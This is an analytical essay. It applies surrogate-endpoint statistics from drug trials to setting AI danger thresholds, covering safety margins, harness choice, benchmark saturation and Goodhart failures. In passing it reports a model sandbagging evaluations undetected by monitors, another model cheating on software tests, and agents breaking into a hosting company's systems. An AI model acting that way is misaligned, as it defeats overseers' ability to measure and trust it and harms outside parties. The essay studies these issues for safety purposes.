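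Some philosophers of medicine treat the arrhythmia drugs as proof that statistical evidence should outrank reasoning about mechanisms. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias* discusses Holman's argument, which blames the influence of drug companies and holds that the case is too weak to support that ranking. Maloney notes that advertisements had played down the drugs' tendency to cause arrhythmias. For judging proxies, it matters more that the mechanism and the correlation both supported this one, and that only the randomised comparison exposed the harm.

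### Prentice's criteria

In the same year, the biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed a formal standard for surrogates. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, requires that a test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. Let *Z* be the treatment, *S* a patient's surrogate measurements so far, and λ the death rate at a given moment among patients still alive. The conditions are:

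- λ(*S*, *Z*) = λ(*S*). Patients with the same surrogate history have the same death rate whichever treatment they received.
- λ(*S*) ≠ λ. The surrogate helps to predict death.
- E[λ(*S*) | *Z*] ≠ E[λ(*S*)]. The treatment's changes to the surrogate alter the average death rate and do not cancel out.

A correlation between the surrogate and death shows only that λ(*S*) ≠ λ. The equality did not hold for the arrhythmia drugs, because patients taking them were more likely to die than placebo patients with the same number of extra beats. It can also fail in the other direction. Beta blockers, another class of heart drug, improved survival after a heart attack, but Maloney says the benefit was apparently unrelated to suppressing extra beats. A regulator who judged beta blockers only by their effect on extra beats could have rejected them despite this benefit.

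A version with straight-line relations makes the equality easier to see. Let α be the treatment's effect on the surrogate, β its effect on the outcome, and γ the change in the outcome that goes with one unit of the surrogate among patients on the same treatment. The part of the effect that bypasses the surrogate is

β_S = β − γα,

and the equality requires it to be zero. Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure by 10 units (α = −10) and each unit goes with 0.3 percentage points of stroke risk (γ = 0.3). If blood pressure is the only route, stroke risk should fall by 3 points. If it falls by only 1 point, β_S = −1 + 3 = 2, so the drug is adding 2 points of risk by some other route.

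A surrogate is valid only for particular treatments. In Prentice's examples, blood pressure might be a valid surrogate when comparing blood-pressure drugs but probably not cholesterol drugs, and smoking might be valid when judging anti-smoking lessons but not a pill to prevent lung cancer. Tumour shrinkage can replace survival only if the cancer treatments do not also affect survival in other ways, such as through toxic side effects. Evidence against a treatment also has limits, and *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors wrongly extended the arrhythmia trial's result to kinds of heart disease the trial did not cover.

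The criteria are hard to apply because they require researchers to show that an effect is exactly zero. Failing to detect an effect is not enough, since the trial may have been too small. Researchers can instead estimate the proportion of the treatment's effect that passes through the surrogate, (β − β_S)/β, but the estimate is usually very uncertain unless the trial is large or the treatment works very well.

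Prentice was somewhat pessimistic about finding good surrogates. In the Multiple Risk Factor Intervention Trial, the treated group's improvements in blood pressure, smoking and cholesterol did not bring the expected reduction in deaths from heart disease. Buyse (2011), in *Statistical validation of surrogate outcome measures*, worries that Prentice's strict definition of a surrogate may have made researchers too pessimistic about finding any good one.

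### Comparing effects across trials

Marc Buyse, Geert Molenberghs and other statisticians developed a method that uses many trials instead of one. For each trial *i*, they estimate the treatment's effects on the surrogate, α_i, and on the outcome, β_i. They then calculate two measures of association, each between 0 and 1.

- R²_indiv is the association between surrogate and outcome among patients, after adjustment for treatment and trial.
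- R²_trial is the share of the variation in β_i that the effects on the surrogate explain. In the simplest version it is the squared correlation between α_i and β_i.

R²_indiv and R²_trial can differ widely. Suppose that in ten cancer trials the patients whose tumours shrink also live longer, because they were fitter from the start. R²_indiv is then high. If the drugs that shrink tumours most are no better than the others at prolonging life, R²_trial is near zero, and a regulator learns almost nothing about a drug's effect on survival from its effect on tumours.

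Agencies that decide which treatments to fund now give the most weight to trial-level evidence. *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments* describes a widely accepted ranking that puts this evidence above association among individuals and puts biological plausibility lowest. In cancer, for example, analysts compare a drug's effect on progression-free survival, the time a patient lives without the disease getting worse, with its effect on how long patients live.

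Data from several trials may not be enough to show how good a surrogate is. Molenberghs and colleagues analysed five trials of the schizophrenia drug risperidone, using a 30-item symptom scale as the surrogate for the doctor's overall judgement of improvement. When they reduced both measures to improved or not improved, R²_trial was about 0.5, with a 95 per cent interval from roughly 0.2 to 0.8, so the scale could be a poor surrogate or a fairly good one.

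### The surrogate threshold effect

A regulator can use earlier trials to estimate how much a new drug must improve the surrogate for the regulator to safely predict a real benefit. This amount, called the surrogate threshold effect, is the smallest effect on the surrogate for which the prediction interval for the effect on the outcome excludes zero.

In earlier trials, a hypothetical class of cancer drugs delayed tumour growth by 3 months and extended life by 2 months on average. Each effect had a standard deviation of 2 months across trials, and the correlation between them was 0.8, so R²_trial was 0.64.

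1. The slope of the prediction line is 0.8 × 2/2 = 0.8. A drug that delays growth by α months should add 2 + 0.8(α − 3) = 0.8α − 0.4 months of life.
2. The standard deviation around that prediction is 2 × √(1 − 0.64) = 1.2 months. The 95 per cent interval therefore extends 1.96 × 1.2 = 2.35 months each way.
3. The lower end of the interval is zero when 0.8α − 0.4 − 2.35 = 0, which gives α = 3.44 months.

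A drug that delays growth by 3 months is predicted to extend life by 2 months, but it misses the threshold because the interval around that prediction, −0.35 to 4.35 months, includes zero. If the correlation across trials were 0.6, the threshold would rise to 4.89 months. If the drugs' effects follow a bell curve, about 41 per cent of drugs in the class would reach the lower threshold and 17 per cent the higher one.

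These figures treat the averages, spreads and correlation as known exactly. With real data they are estimates, and the added uncertainty usually raises the threshold. Molenberghs and colleagues note that this uncertainty can make a surrogate useless in practice even when it looks valid in principle. The method also assumes that the new drug resembles the old ones, and a drug that works by a different mechanism may not follow the line at all.

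### The surrogate paradox

The arrhythmia drugs are the standard example of the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves the surrogate, and better surrogate values are associated with better outcomes, but the treatment makes the outcome worse. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) points out that this can happen even when the surrogate is known to cause the outcome.

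A drug can improve a marker that helps patients survive on average and still cause deaths, as an extreme invented case shows. Suppose that 60 of 100 patients have a bad blood marker that doesn't affect their survival, while the other 40 have a good marker and would die if it turned bad. A drug that reverses everyone's marker raises the share with a good marker from 40 to 60 per cent, but it kills 40 patients because it improves the marker only in people whose survival doesn't depend on it.

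Parast and colleagues identified conditions that together rule out the paradox, and *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) restates them. Let *S*₁ and *Y*₁ be the surrogate and outcome with treatment, and *S*₀ and *Y*₀ the same without it, where higher values are better.

- Within each group, the chance of a good outcome, P(*Y* > *y* | *S* = *s*), rises with *s*.
- Treatment shifts the surrogate upwards: P(*S*₁ > *s*) ≥ P(*S*₀ > *s*) for every *s*.
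- At the same surrogate value, treated patients do at least as well: P(*Y*₁ > *y* | *S*₁ = *s*) ≥ P(*Y*₀ > *y* | *S*₀ = *s*) for every *s*.

These conditions are enough to rule out overall harm from the treatment. If the untreated patients had the better surrogate values that occur under treatment, their outcomes would be no worse on average, because higher values go with better outcomes. Treated patients with the same values do at least as well, so the treatment can't make outcomes worse on average.

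Unlike Prentice's equality, these conditions allow a treatment to have extra benefits outside the surrogate, as beta blockers did, but not extra harm. A trial that measures only the surrogate can confirm the upward shift, but it cannot show that treated patients do as well as untreated patients with the same surrogate value. For a new drug, this remains an assumption until researchers have outcome data.

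*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* lists VanderWeele's questions for assessing this danger beforehand: whether the treatment might do harm by a route outside the surrogate, whether something else might explain the link between surrogate and outcome, and whether the treatment might change the surrogate in different people from those whose outcome depends on it. Answering them requires judgement, but the question about harm would have been useful in the arrhythmia case. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* reports that safety data from 1980 and 1985 had already linked flecainide to new arrhythmias, particularly in people with heart disease.

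### Changing the proxy by the means people will use

The medical evidence supports requiring more than a correlation between a proxy and its target. A proxy is suitable for triggering decisions only if changing it by the means people will actually use also changes the target.

In the invented weapons example, a company could lower its model's score from 61 to 55 per cent by removing laboratory manuals from the training data, or by training the model to answer that type of question wrongly. Removing the manuals might reduce the help the model gives to a weapon-maker, while training it to give wrong answers might leave most of that help intact. The score would be 55 per cent either way, so its validity depends on which method the company uses.

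A correlation between benchmark scores across models resembles the association among patients, because it compares models as they are. To get the equivalent of trial-level evidence, researchers could modify several models with each method that developers are likely to use, then measure the change in the score and in how well untrained people perform a harmless stand-in task with the model's help. If the two changes rise and fall together across methods, the score can support a decision about models altered in those ways, but a new method would need its own check.

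### Approving a drug before the evidence is complete

Patients can die while researchers wait for outcome data. Prentice observed that cancer-prevention trials that count new cancers must be so large and expensive that researchers had run only a handful, so insisting on them can leave us with no evidence. During the AIDS epidemic, the drug zidovudine's impressive early results and pressure for faster evaluation led researchers to use the count of CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, in place of survival, despite concerns about its limitations.

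Regulators handle unproven surrogates mainly through accelerated approval. The US Food and Drug Administration can approve a drug for a serious disease based on a surrogate that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit. The company must then run trials to confirm the benefit, and the agency can withdraw the approval if the trials do not confirm it.

Whether early approval is worth the risk depends on how much harm a bad drug could do. Suppose a disease kills 10,000 people a year and a drug that works would save 2,000 of them. If a drug that fails would cause 500 extra deaths, early approval saves lives on average if the drug has more than a 20 per cent chance of working. If failure would multiply deaths by 2.4, as in the arrhythmia trial, it would cause 14,000 extra deaths, and the chance of working would have to exceed 87.5 per cent. This helps to explain why regulators reserve the faster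 route for serious diseases. When most patients would soon die anyway, a bad drug can add few deaths. The heart-attack survivors on placebo had a death rate of only 3.5 per cent, so a bad drug could add far more.

The arrangement also depends on the confirming trial taking place. A company already earning money from a drug has little reason to hurry, and patients have little reason to join a trial and risk getting a placebo when their doctor can prescribe the drug. A regulator can reduce the problem by requiring the trial to be under way before approval and by making the approval lapse if results don't arrive by a fixed date.

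A regulator could treat an AI score the same way, acting on it at once but setting a date by which an experiment must confirm that the score predicts real danger. This works for restrictions and for limited access to a model, because the regulator can lift or tighten them later. It does not work for permission to publish a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, because nobody can withdraw copies that people have already downloaded.

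## Setting the threshold and the safety margin

A proxy can pass every check and still trigger action too early or too late if its threshold is in the wrong place. To choose a threshold, a company or regulator has to decide how much risk of a miss it will accept, then allow for errors in the test and for the time its response will take.

### The cost of each mistake

Let *p* be the probability, given all the evidence, that a model is over the critical level. A false alarm costs *C_F*, the loss from acting on a harmless model. A miss costs *C_M*, the harm that action would have prevented. If the company acts, its expected loss from a mistake is (1 − *p*)*C_F*. If it does nothing, its expected loss is *pC_M*. Acting is better when *pC_M* > (1 − *p*)*C_F*, which rearranges to

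*p* > *C_F* / (*C_F* + *C_M*).

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the company should act once *p* exceeds 1/21, or about 5 per cent. The threshold is 50 per cent if the two errors are equally bad, and about 1 per cent if a miss is 100 times as bad. Only the ratio matters, so the company doesn't have to estimate the monetary cost of a catastrophe.

In the earlier example of a proxy with a correlation of 0.9, a model has a 1/21 probability of being over the critical level when its score is about 1.02 standard deviations above the mean, well below the original threshold of 1.645. If each miss counts as 20 false alarms, lowering the threshold to about 1.0 reduces the weighted total of mistakes among 10,000 models from the equivalent of about 3,800 false alarms to 1,600.

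People will disagree about the ratio, partly because false alarms and misses harm different people. A developer loses sales when a false alarm delays a release, but an attack mostly harms others. If the developer bears the whole loss from a false alarm and a tenth of the loss from a miss, a ratio of 20 becomes 2, and the developer would wait until *p* reached 33 per cent.

The rule also sets a different threshold for each action. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) notes that developers may send more models than necessary for further assessment, which makes sense because extra testing is a small burden. Halting a company's research is a much larger burden, so it requires a higher probability.

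### Why "cannot rule it out" can be enough

A company that acts only when tests have shown a model to be dangerous is in effect waiting for a high *p*. If "shown" means 95 per cent, waiting is justified only if a false alarm is 19 times as bad as a miss. For severe harms, most people would say instead that a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm. The company should then act unless the evidence pushes *p* below about 5 per cent. "We cannot rule it out" can reasonably be taken to mean that *p* is above that threshold. Without some such figure the phrase is too strict to use, because no test can rule anything out completely.

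OpenAI applied a standard of this kind to GPT-6 Astra in August 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. The framework requires safeguards during development for Critical models. Work on safeguards begins when a model appears likely to cross a threshold, even before a formal decision.

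OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level, based on a few days of internal evaluations and on expert assessments. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that development would also slow until the right safeguards were in place.

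On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) replaced the earlier judgement that OpenAI "cannot rule out" the model meeting the threshold with a finding that it did. Astra had scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws might have appeared in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August. Astra far outperformed its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws during the test. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a hardened browser's protections and took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

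If OpenAI had waited for this proof, its staff would have spent another 25 days working with Astra under weaker controls. OpenAI still had a lot of discretion. It published no probability, so outsiders cannot tell whether it acted at 5 per cent or at 50. The April 2025 version of its framework also requires it to halt further development until it has specified safeguards for the Critical level. In August, however, OpenAI paused only the work that did not meet its new controls. It also paused some frontier training for two weeks, but that was because its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

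Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might slow or stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity. At first, only a small group of testers could use the model for advanced cyber work, so many defenders had to wait for a tool that could have helped them find flaws. These harms to legitimate users belong in *C_F* even when the model is dangerous to release without restrictions, because a less restrictive safeguard might have given the same protection.

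### What the safety margin has to cover

The probability that matters is the probability of being over the critical level by the time the response takes effect. A test result can understate it for four reasons:

- Measurement error: a finite set of tasks gives an uncertain estimate, even if the testers do everything right.
- Incomplete elicitation: attackers may get more out of a model than the testers did. OpenAI treats any single attempt at elicitation as a lower bound on what the model can do. The Frontier Model Forum mentions two remedies, a buffer for better techniques and an expiry date on results.
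- Progress between tests: a model that passes just below the threshold may be followed by a stronger version before the next test.
- Time needed to act: building safeguards, or getting a regulator's order through, can take weeks or months.

A model might also underperform deliberately, which is another reason to allow for incomplete elicitation. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could sandbag on evaluations without its monitors detecting it, though this was in adversarial tests that pushed the model to evade the monitors.

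For an ability that grows by a constant percentage, the margin is a product of factors. Let *m* be the upper error factor of the test and *e* the factor by which better elicitation could raise the result. Let *g* be the gap between tests, *a* the time needed to act and *d* the doubling time. The threshold is then

*t* = *q\** / (*m* × *e* × 2^((*g* + *a*)/*d*)).

### An illustrative calculation

Suppose a company decides that its models become too dangerous to use without new safeguards once they can complete tasks that take a human expert 32 hours. It measures this with METR's 50 per cent time horizon, the task length at which a model is predicted to succeed half the time. The 32-hour figure is invented, so the result only illustrates the method.

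1. The ability of the company's latest models doubles every 4 months, and the company needs 4 months to get from a test result to working safeguards. Models will therefore be twice as capable when the safeguards arrive, which lowers the threshold from 32 hours to 16.
2. METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, was at least 16 hours, with a 95 per cent interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The upper end is about 3.4 times the central figure.
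3. Dividing 16 by 3.4 gives a threshold of about 4.7 hours.

The company would have to act when its test shows 4.7 hours, although it is worried about 32. At the assumed rate, successive models would take 11 months to cover that gap. Four of those months are for building the safeguards, and the other seven allow for error in the test. If the error factor were 1.5, the threshold would rise to 10.7 hours and the company could wait almost five months longer. Better tests can therefore be very useful to a developer who wants to avoid early restrictions.

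The upper end of a 95 per cent interval leaves about a 2.5 per cent chance that the true value is higher, which is stricter than the cost rule requires when a miss is 20 times as costly. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a 5 per cent chance gives an error factor of about 2.8 and a threshold of 5.7 hours.

The threshold also depends on the response time. OpenAI released Astra with new safeguards about four weeks after it first said it could not rule out the Critical level. With one month to act instead of four, the threshold would be 7.9 hours. The calculation assumes continuous testing and perfect elicitation. If tests were two months apart and better tools could raise the result by half, the four-month threshold would fall from 4.7 to 2.2 hours. Using pessimistic values for every factor can make the threshold stricter than intended, since the worst cases are unlikely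 to occur together.

We can roughly check the 4.7-hour threshold against what happened. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives time horizons of about 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The second figure is twice the estimate for GPT-5.2 two months earlier, so GPT-5.2, at about 6 hours, would have fired the trigger. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR's November update found that Astra, released in September 2026, could finish tasks of about a working week. If so, a model passed 32 hours about nine months after the trigger would have fired, which would have left more than enough time for the safeguards. The comparison is loose because Faisal was relaying another outlet's account and METR had changed its set of tasks by then.

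### Fixing the procedure in advance

A carefully calculated threshold is of little use if the company can choose the measuring procedure after seeing the results. That choice can greatly affect scores on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games that a model must work out for itself. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two best scores for the same model on the same day, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent.

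The difference came from the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. In ARC Prize's standard harness, which is the same for every developer, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one step to the next and compresses long conversations. With the standard harness, Astra's score ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 per cent, depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed. With the adapter, it never fell below 96.7 per cent.

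A trigger set at 80 per cent would have fired with one harness but not the other. People also compared scores across the two harnesses. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how Astra's 99.9 per cent circulated alongside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, which came from the standard harness. The Next Web had made the same comparison in its launch coverage.

The standard harness is better for comparing developers because it treats their models alike, but for a danger threshold, the company should use the strongest setup an attacker could plausibly have, as OpenAI's framework does. The written rule should specify the harness, the amount of reasoning, the number of attempts, the spending limit and the treatment of cheating. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that METR's estimate for the model ranged from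 11.3 to over 270 hours depending on how cheating was treated.

The Frontier Model Forum sees an argument against writing everything down beforehand. Evaluation methods are young, and testers often discover design flaws only while running the test. A fixed harness will also fall behind as attackers' tools improve. A company can deal with both problems by setting the rule for choosing the harness in advance, such as "the highest score from any publicly available harness on the test date", and by publishing the original result next to any corrected one. An outside reviewer should approve corrections that lower the score, because those benefit the company.

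### When a test can no longer rule danger out

A test becomes saturated when most models score near the top, and it can then no longer show that a model is harmless. Suppose 20 per cent of new models are dangerous, and that 95 per cent of dangerous models pass a test but only 20 per cent of harmless ones do. A model that fails has a 1.5 per cent chance of being dangerous, low enough to rule out danger under the 5 per cent rule. A few years later, 90 per cent of harmless models pass too. A model that passes now has a 21 per cent chance of being dangerous, barely above the 20 per cent chance before testing. Because nine models in ten pass, the company has to restrict nearly all new models or find a harder test.

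METR's time horizon reached this point in 2026. METR fits a curve to a model's successes and failures on tasks that skilled people have timed. Without long tasks that the model fails, the estimate has no upper bound. METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, and from that date its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current tasks. Only five of the 228 tasks were that long, according to The Decoder.

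Well before that notice, the test could no longer rule out some dangers. METR's central estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 in February was 12 hours, but Lee gives its interval as 5 to 66 hours, so a company with a critical level of 32 hours could not have used the result to show that the model was below that level. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have changed the estimate to 8 or 20 hours.

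Longer tasks solve the problem for a while, but they are expensive. METR pays its human testers at least $50 an hour, so one person's attempt at a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000, and few experienced programmers can spare a month. METR added much longer tasks in its November update and found that progress on them was still exponential, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models did worse on work that depends on judgement, and METR staff considered none of the evaluations that models designed for them useful. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) titled the update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and they warn later in the title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

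New tests can saturate quickly. In April 2026 Semafor reported that even the best models scored below 1 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 and suggested the test could serve as an early warning of artificial general intelligence. By September one model had a nearly perfect score using one harness. Anyone who bases a trigger on a test should therefore decide beforehand what happens when the test saturates. The cautious choice is to treat a saturated test as unable to rule out danger, so that the trigger fires unless the company has a harder test ready.

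### Early and late indicators

Companies also have to choose between indicators that give early warning and those that show a change only after it has happened. During training, developers can track how well a model predicts text in a scientific field, or run quick benchmarks. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that nobody can reliably predict real-world capabilities from these results, but an unusual jump can still justify closer testing.

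OpenAI has one leading and one lagging indicator for AI that speeds up AI research, and either is enough for the Critical level. The leading indicator is a superhuman research-scientist agent. The lagging indicator is a full generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. At the Critical level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified suitable safeguards. Anthropic sets its corresponding threshold lower, at a doubling of the pace of progress.

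The main criticism of the fivefold threshold is that it triggers too late. If "several months" means six, the company would make two and a half years of progress at the 2024 pace before having to stop, in addition to whatever it gained while accelerating. Six months at twice the pace would bring one year of progress. The leading indicator gives little extra warning, because a model must already do research better than people to meet it, and the framework doesn't specify a test for this. It also doesn't define a generation or specify the number of months, so the company has a lot of room to argue that the threshold has not been reached.

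A late indicator measures the acceleration itself, so false alarms should be rare, and a company that has made five years of progress in one can hardly dismiss the result as a quirk of a benchmark. But *C_M* is the harm that acting would prevent, and the later the trigger fires, the less harm is left to prevent. A late indicator is therefore a poor choice for a halt meant to give people time to prepare.

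Evidence from Anthropic shows how much depends on the choice. METR reported on 5 November 2026 after investigating the company for 11 weeks. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This is far below five, and it neither proves a doubling nor comes close to ruling one out. If the errors roughly follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the true figure has about a 40 per cent chance of exceeding 2, so the cost rule favours acting if a miss is more than 1.5 times as harmful as a false alarm.

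The blogger thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied to METR's findings that the company would publish its own analysis in the following weeks, including where it stood against its policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

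The estimate is less certain than its interval suggests. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's overall range as 1.3 to 3 and notes that progress may have been unusually slow in the period METR used for comparison. The ratio also depends on the spacing of the index, which no benchmark result can confirm. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning. Anthropic's earlier estimate was 1.7, and METR's was higher because it included unreleased Anthropic models. A trigger based only on public models would therefore fire later, so the rule should state which models count.

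### Intermediate warning levels

Some thresholds describe a final state that nobody can safely test. Anthropic has two such thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers help with known weapons, and CB-2 covers help with new ones. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had crossed CB-1 but not CB-2, but it added protections for both. It therefore did not require a finding that the model had crossed CB-2 before adding protections against new weapons.

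Supporters of intermediate levels argue that thresholds of this kind are biased towards "not crossed". A company can show that its model is below CB-2 by pointing to one missing step, but to show that the model is over CB-2, it needs evidence about the whole path to a weapon, which it cannot ethically test from end to end. Suppose an attack has five steps and an untrained person has a 50 per cent chance of completing each, which gives a 3 per cent chance of overall success. A model that raises the chance to 90 per cent for four of the steps, but doesn't help with the fifth, raises the overall chance to 33 per cent. The company could truthfully report that one obstacle remains, even though the attack is now about ten times as likely to succeed.

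An intermediate level would instead be tied to something testers can measure, such as how long untrained people take to complete one laboratory step with the model's help, or how often an expert has to correct them. The company would commit to a response before seeing the result. The cost rule supports this, because cheap precautions are worth taking at probabilities far too low to justify a halt. With invented costs, the levels might look like this:

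| Action | Cost of a false alarm, if a miss costs 1,000 | Act when the probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| More thorough testing | 5 | 0.5% |
| Tighter security and limited access | 50 | 4.8% |
| Halt to development | 250 | 20% |

There are good arguments against adding levels. Each new level needs its own validated proxy, and experts may choose the wrong step. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a model can fail a test of one bottleneck and still help an attacker in ways nobody tested. More levels mean more false alarms, and staff may stop taking frequent warnings seriously. A company could also answer each warning with a modest precaution and never stop. Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5 can support either side, because the company added protections without an intermediate level but was free not to.

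OpenAI's High level in effect served as an intermediate warning for Astra. The company first treated a released model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, and says it strengthened its cyber safeguards with each later launch. When OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level in August, it had six months of work to build on. Another level halfway between High and Critical might have given three or four months' notice of the September finding. A company could tighten security or limit access in that time. But an experiment with human participants can take months, so the company would need to have it ready before the warning came.

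## Predicting how people will adapt to the threshold

A safety margin can cover errors in a test, but a regulator can't use it to predict how far developers will go to change their scores. Once a threshold is public, any developer with a model near it can work out what a lower score would be worth. The regulator can make the same estimate before choosing the threshold.

### Four ways a proxy fails under pressure

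Goodhart's law covers several kinds of failure with different causes. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four, which often occur together.

- Regressional: a score is partly the target quantity and partly noise, so picking the highest scores also picks favourable noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Tall people tend to be better at basketball, but the tallest candidate is probably not the best player.
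- Extremal: the relation between proxy and target holds in the range where people observed it and breaks down outside that range. A wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was built for, so a reading near its limit can mean much more damage than the usual relation suggests.
- Causal: someone acts on the proxy, or on something connected to it, and the action changes the relation. An engineer who fills a windy site with windmills slows the wind there, and the old measurements no longer predict how much power the site will produce.
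- Adversarial: another party with different goals changes the proxy. In a well-known story, which may not be true, British officials in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it.

Selecting by the proxy is enough to cause regressional and extremal failures, even if nobody intends them. Causal failures require someone to act, but that can be a well-meaning regulator. Only adversarial failures require a second party with its own goals, and that party may still follow the rules.

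*Embedded Agency* calls regressional failure the easiest to deal with, because a statistician can correct for it. If a score is two standard deviations above the mean and its correlation with the target is 0.9, the best estimate of the target is 1.8 standard deviations above the mean. This correction makes the estimates right on average, but individual estimates still contain error. Extremal failure is harder to anticipate, because the relation between score and target can change sharply where there are no data.

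All four could affect the invented weapons test. Noise in the score can make the test miss models just above the critical level. A relation researchers established with chatbots may not hold for agents. A company that trains its model on laboratory questions to make it more useful may raise the score without making the model more helpful to a weapon-maker. A company could also game the test by training the model to answer those questions wrongly, which would keep its score under 60 per cent.

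The model itself could also be the adversary. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes this as unlikely for the models in its experiments, which were too weak, but plausible for later ones. In 2026, OpenAI found that Astra could hide deliberate underperformance from its monitors when testers pushed it to, which makes this a practical concern.

### When harder selection stops helping

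A developer can train many versions of a model and keep the one that scores best, which improves the score without cheating. Whether that version is really better depends largely on how often the test's errors are very large.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang study this with the formula *M* = *G* + *ξ*, where *G* is the goal, *M* is the measure and *ξ* is the error. Higher values are better. They assume that the error is independent of the goal, so good and bad cases are equally likely to have their scores raised by error. In their model, someone keeps only the cases with *M* above a minimum *m*, then raises *m*.

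If the goal and the error both follow bell curves, raising the minimum score on the measure keeps selecting cases that do better on the goal. When the error has a quarter of the goal's variance, each extra point on the measure corresponds to an average of 0.8 more points on the goal, however high the minimum. Among the selected cases, the correlation between measure and goal falls towards zero as the minimum rises, but very slowly.

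The outcome changes when the goal has an upper limit and the error does not. Suppose the goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so its average without selection is 0.5. The table compares two kinds of error. The first is exponential with an average of 0.1, so large errors are very rare. The second follows a power law, a heavy-tailed distribution in which huge errors are unusual but far from negligible. Here every error is at least 0.1, and the chance of one larger than *x* is (0.1/*x*)^2.5.

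| Minimum score *m* | Average goal, exponential errors | Average goal, power-law errors |
|---|---|---|
| No minimum | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.05 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.52 |

Stricter selection eventually stops helping but does no damage if errors are exponential, whereas power-law errors cause it to undo most of the earlier gain. A case can score 10 only if its error is at least 9, and since errors are independent of the goal, cases with such errors are hardly better than average. This doesn't require extreme selection. A minimum score of 1.05 keeps about one case in nine under power-law errors, and a minimum of 2 keeps about one in 700.

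El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a rough rule for power-law errors of this kind. If the correlation between measure and goal is *ρ*, selecting a smaller share of cases than √(1/*ρ*² − 1) can be counterproductive. That share is about half at a correlation of 0.9 and 14 per cent at 0.99. Selecting the top 5 per cent would require a correlation of nearly 0.999. The rule comes from an approximation for small errors, so the figure for 0.9 is only a loose guide.

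When the goal also follows a power law, the outcome depends on which tail is heavier. If very good cases are more common than very large errors, an extreme score is good evidence of a very good case, and the measure gets better as selection gets stricter. If very large errors are more common, selection eventually does damage, though perhaps only when it is very strict. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's examples, this happened only when they selected about one case in four million.

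If a proxy's errors are independent of the goal, selecting on the proxy can't lower the goal's average, because better cases are always at least as likely to pass. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which errors do depend on the goal and stricter selection makes the goal worse without limit. The error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, but the worst cases have the heaviest-tailed errors.

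Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption of independence in two settings. In the first, goal and error follow a joint bell curve with variances *a* and *b* and covariance *c*. For a high minimum *m*, the average goal among the selected cases is about

*m*(*a* + *c*)/(*a* + *b* + 2*c*).

The expected value of the goal keeps rising with *m* as long as the goal varies more than the error. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.25, each extra point of *m* raises the expected goal by 0.8 points if *c* = 0, about 0.70 if *c* = 0.3 and about 1.08 if *c* = −0.3. They call this outcome benign because the goal keeps improving, although the measure becomes less informative about the selected cases.

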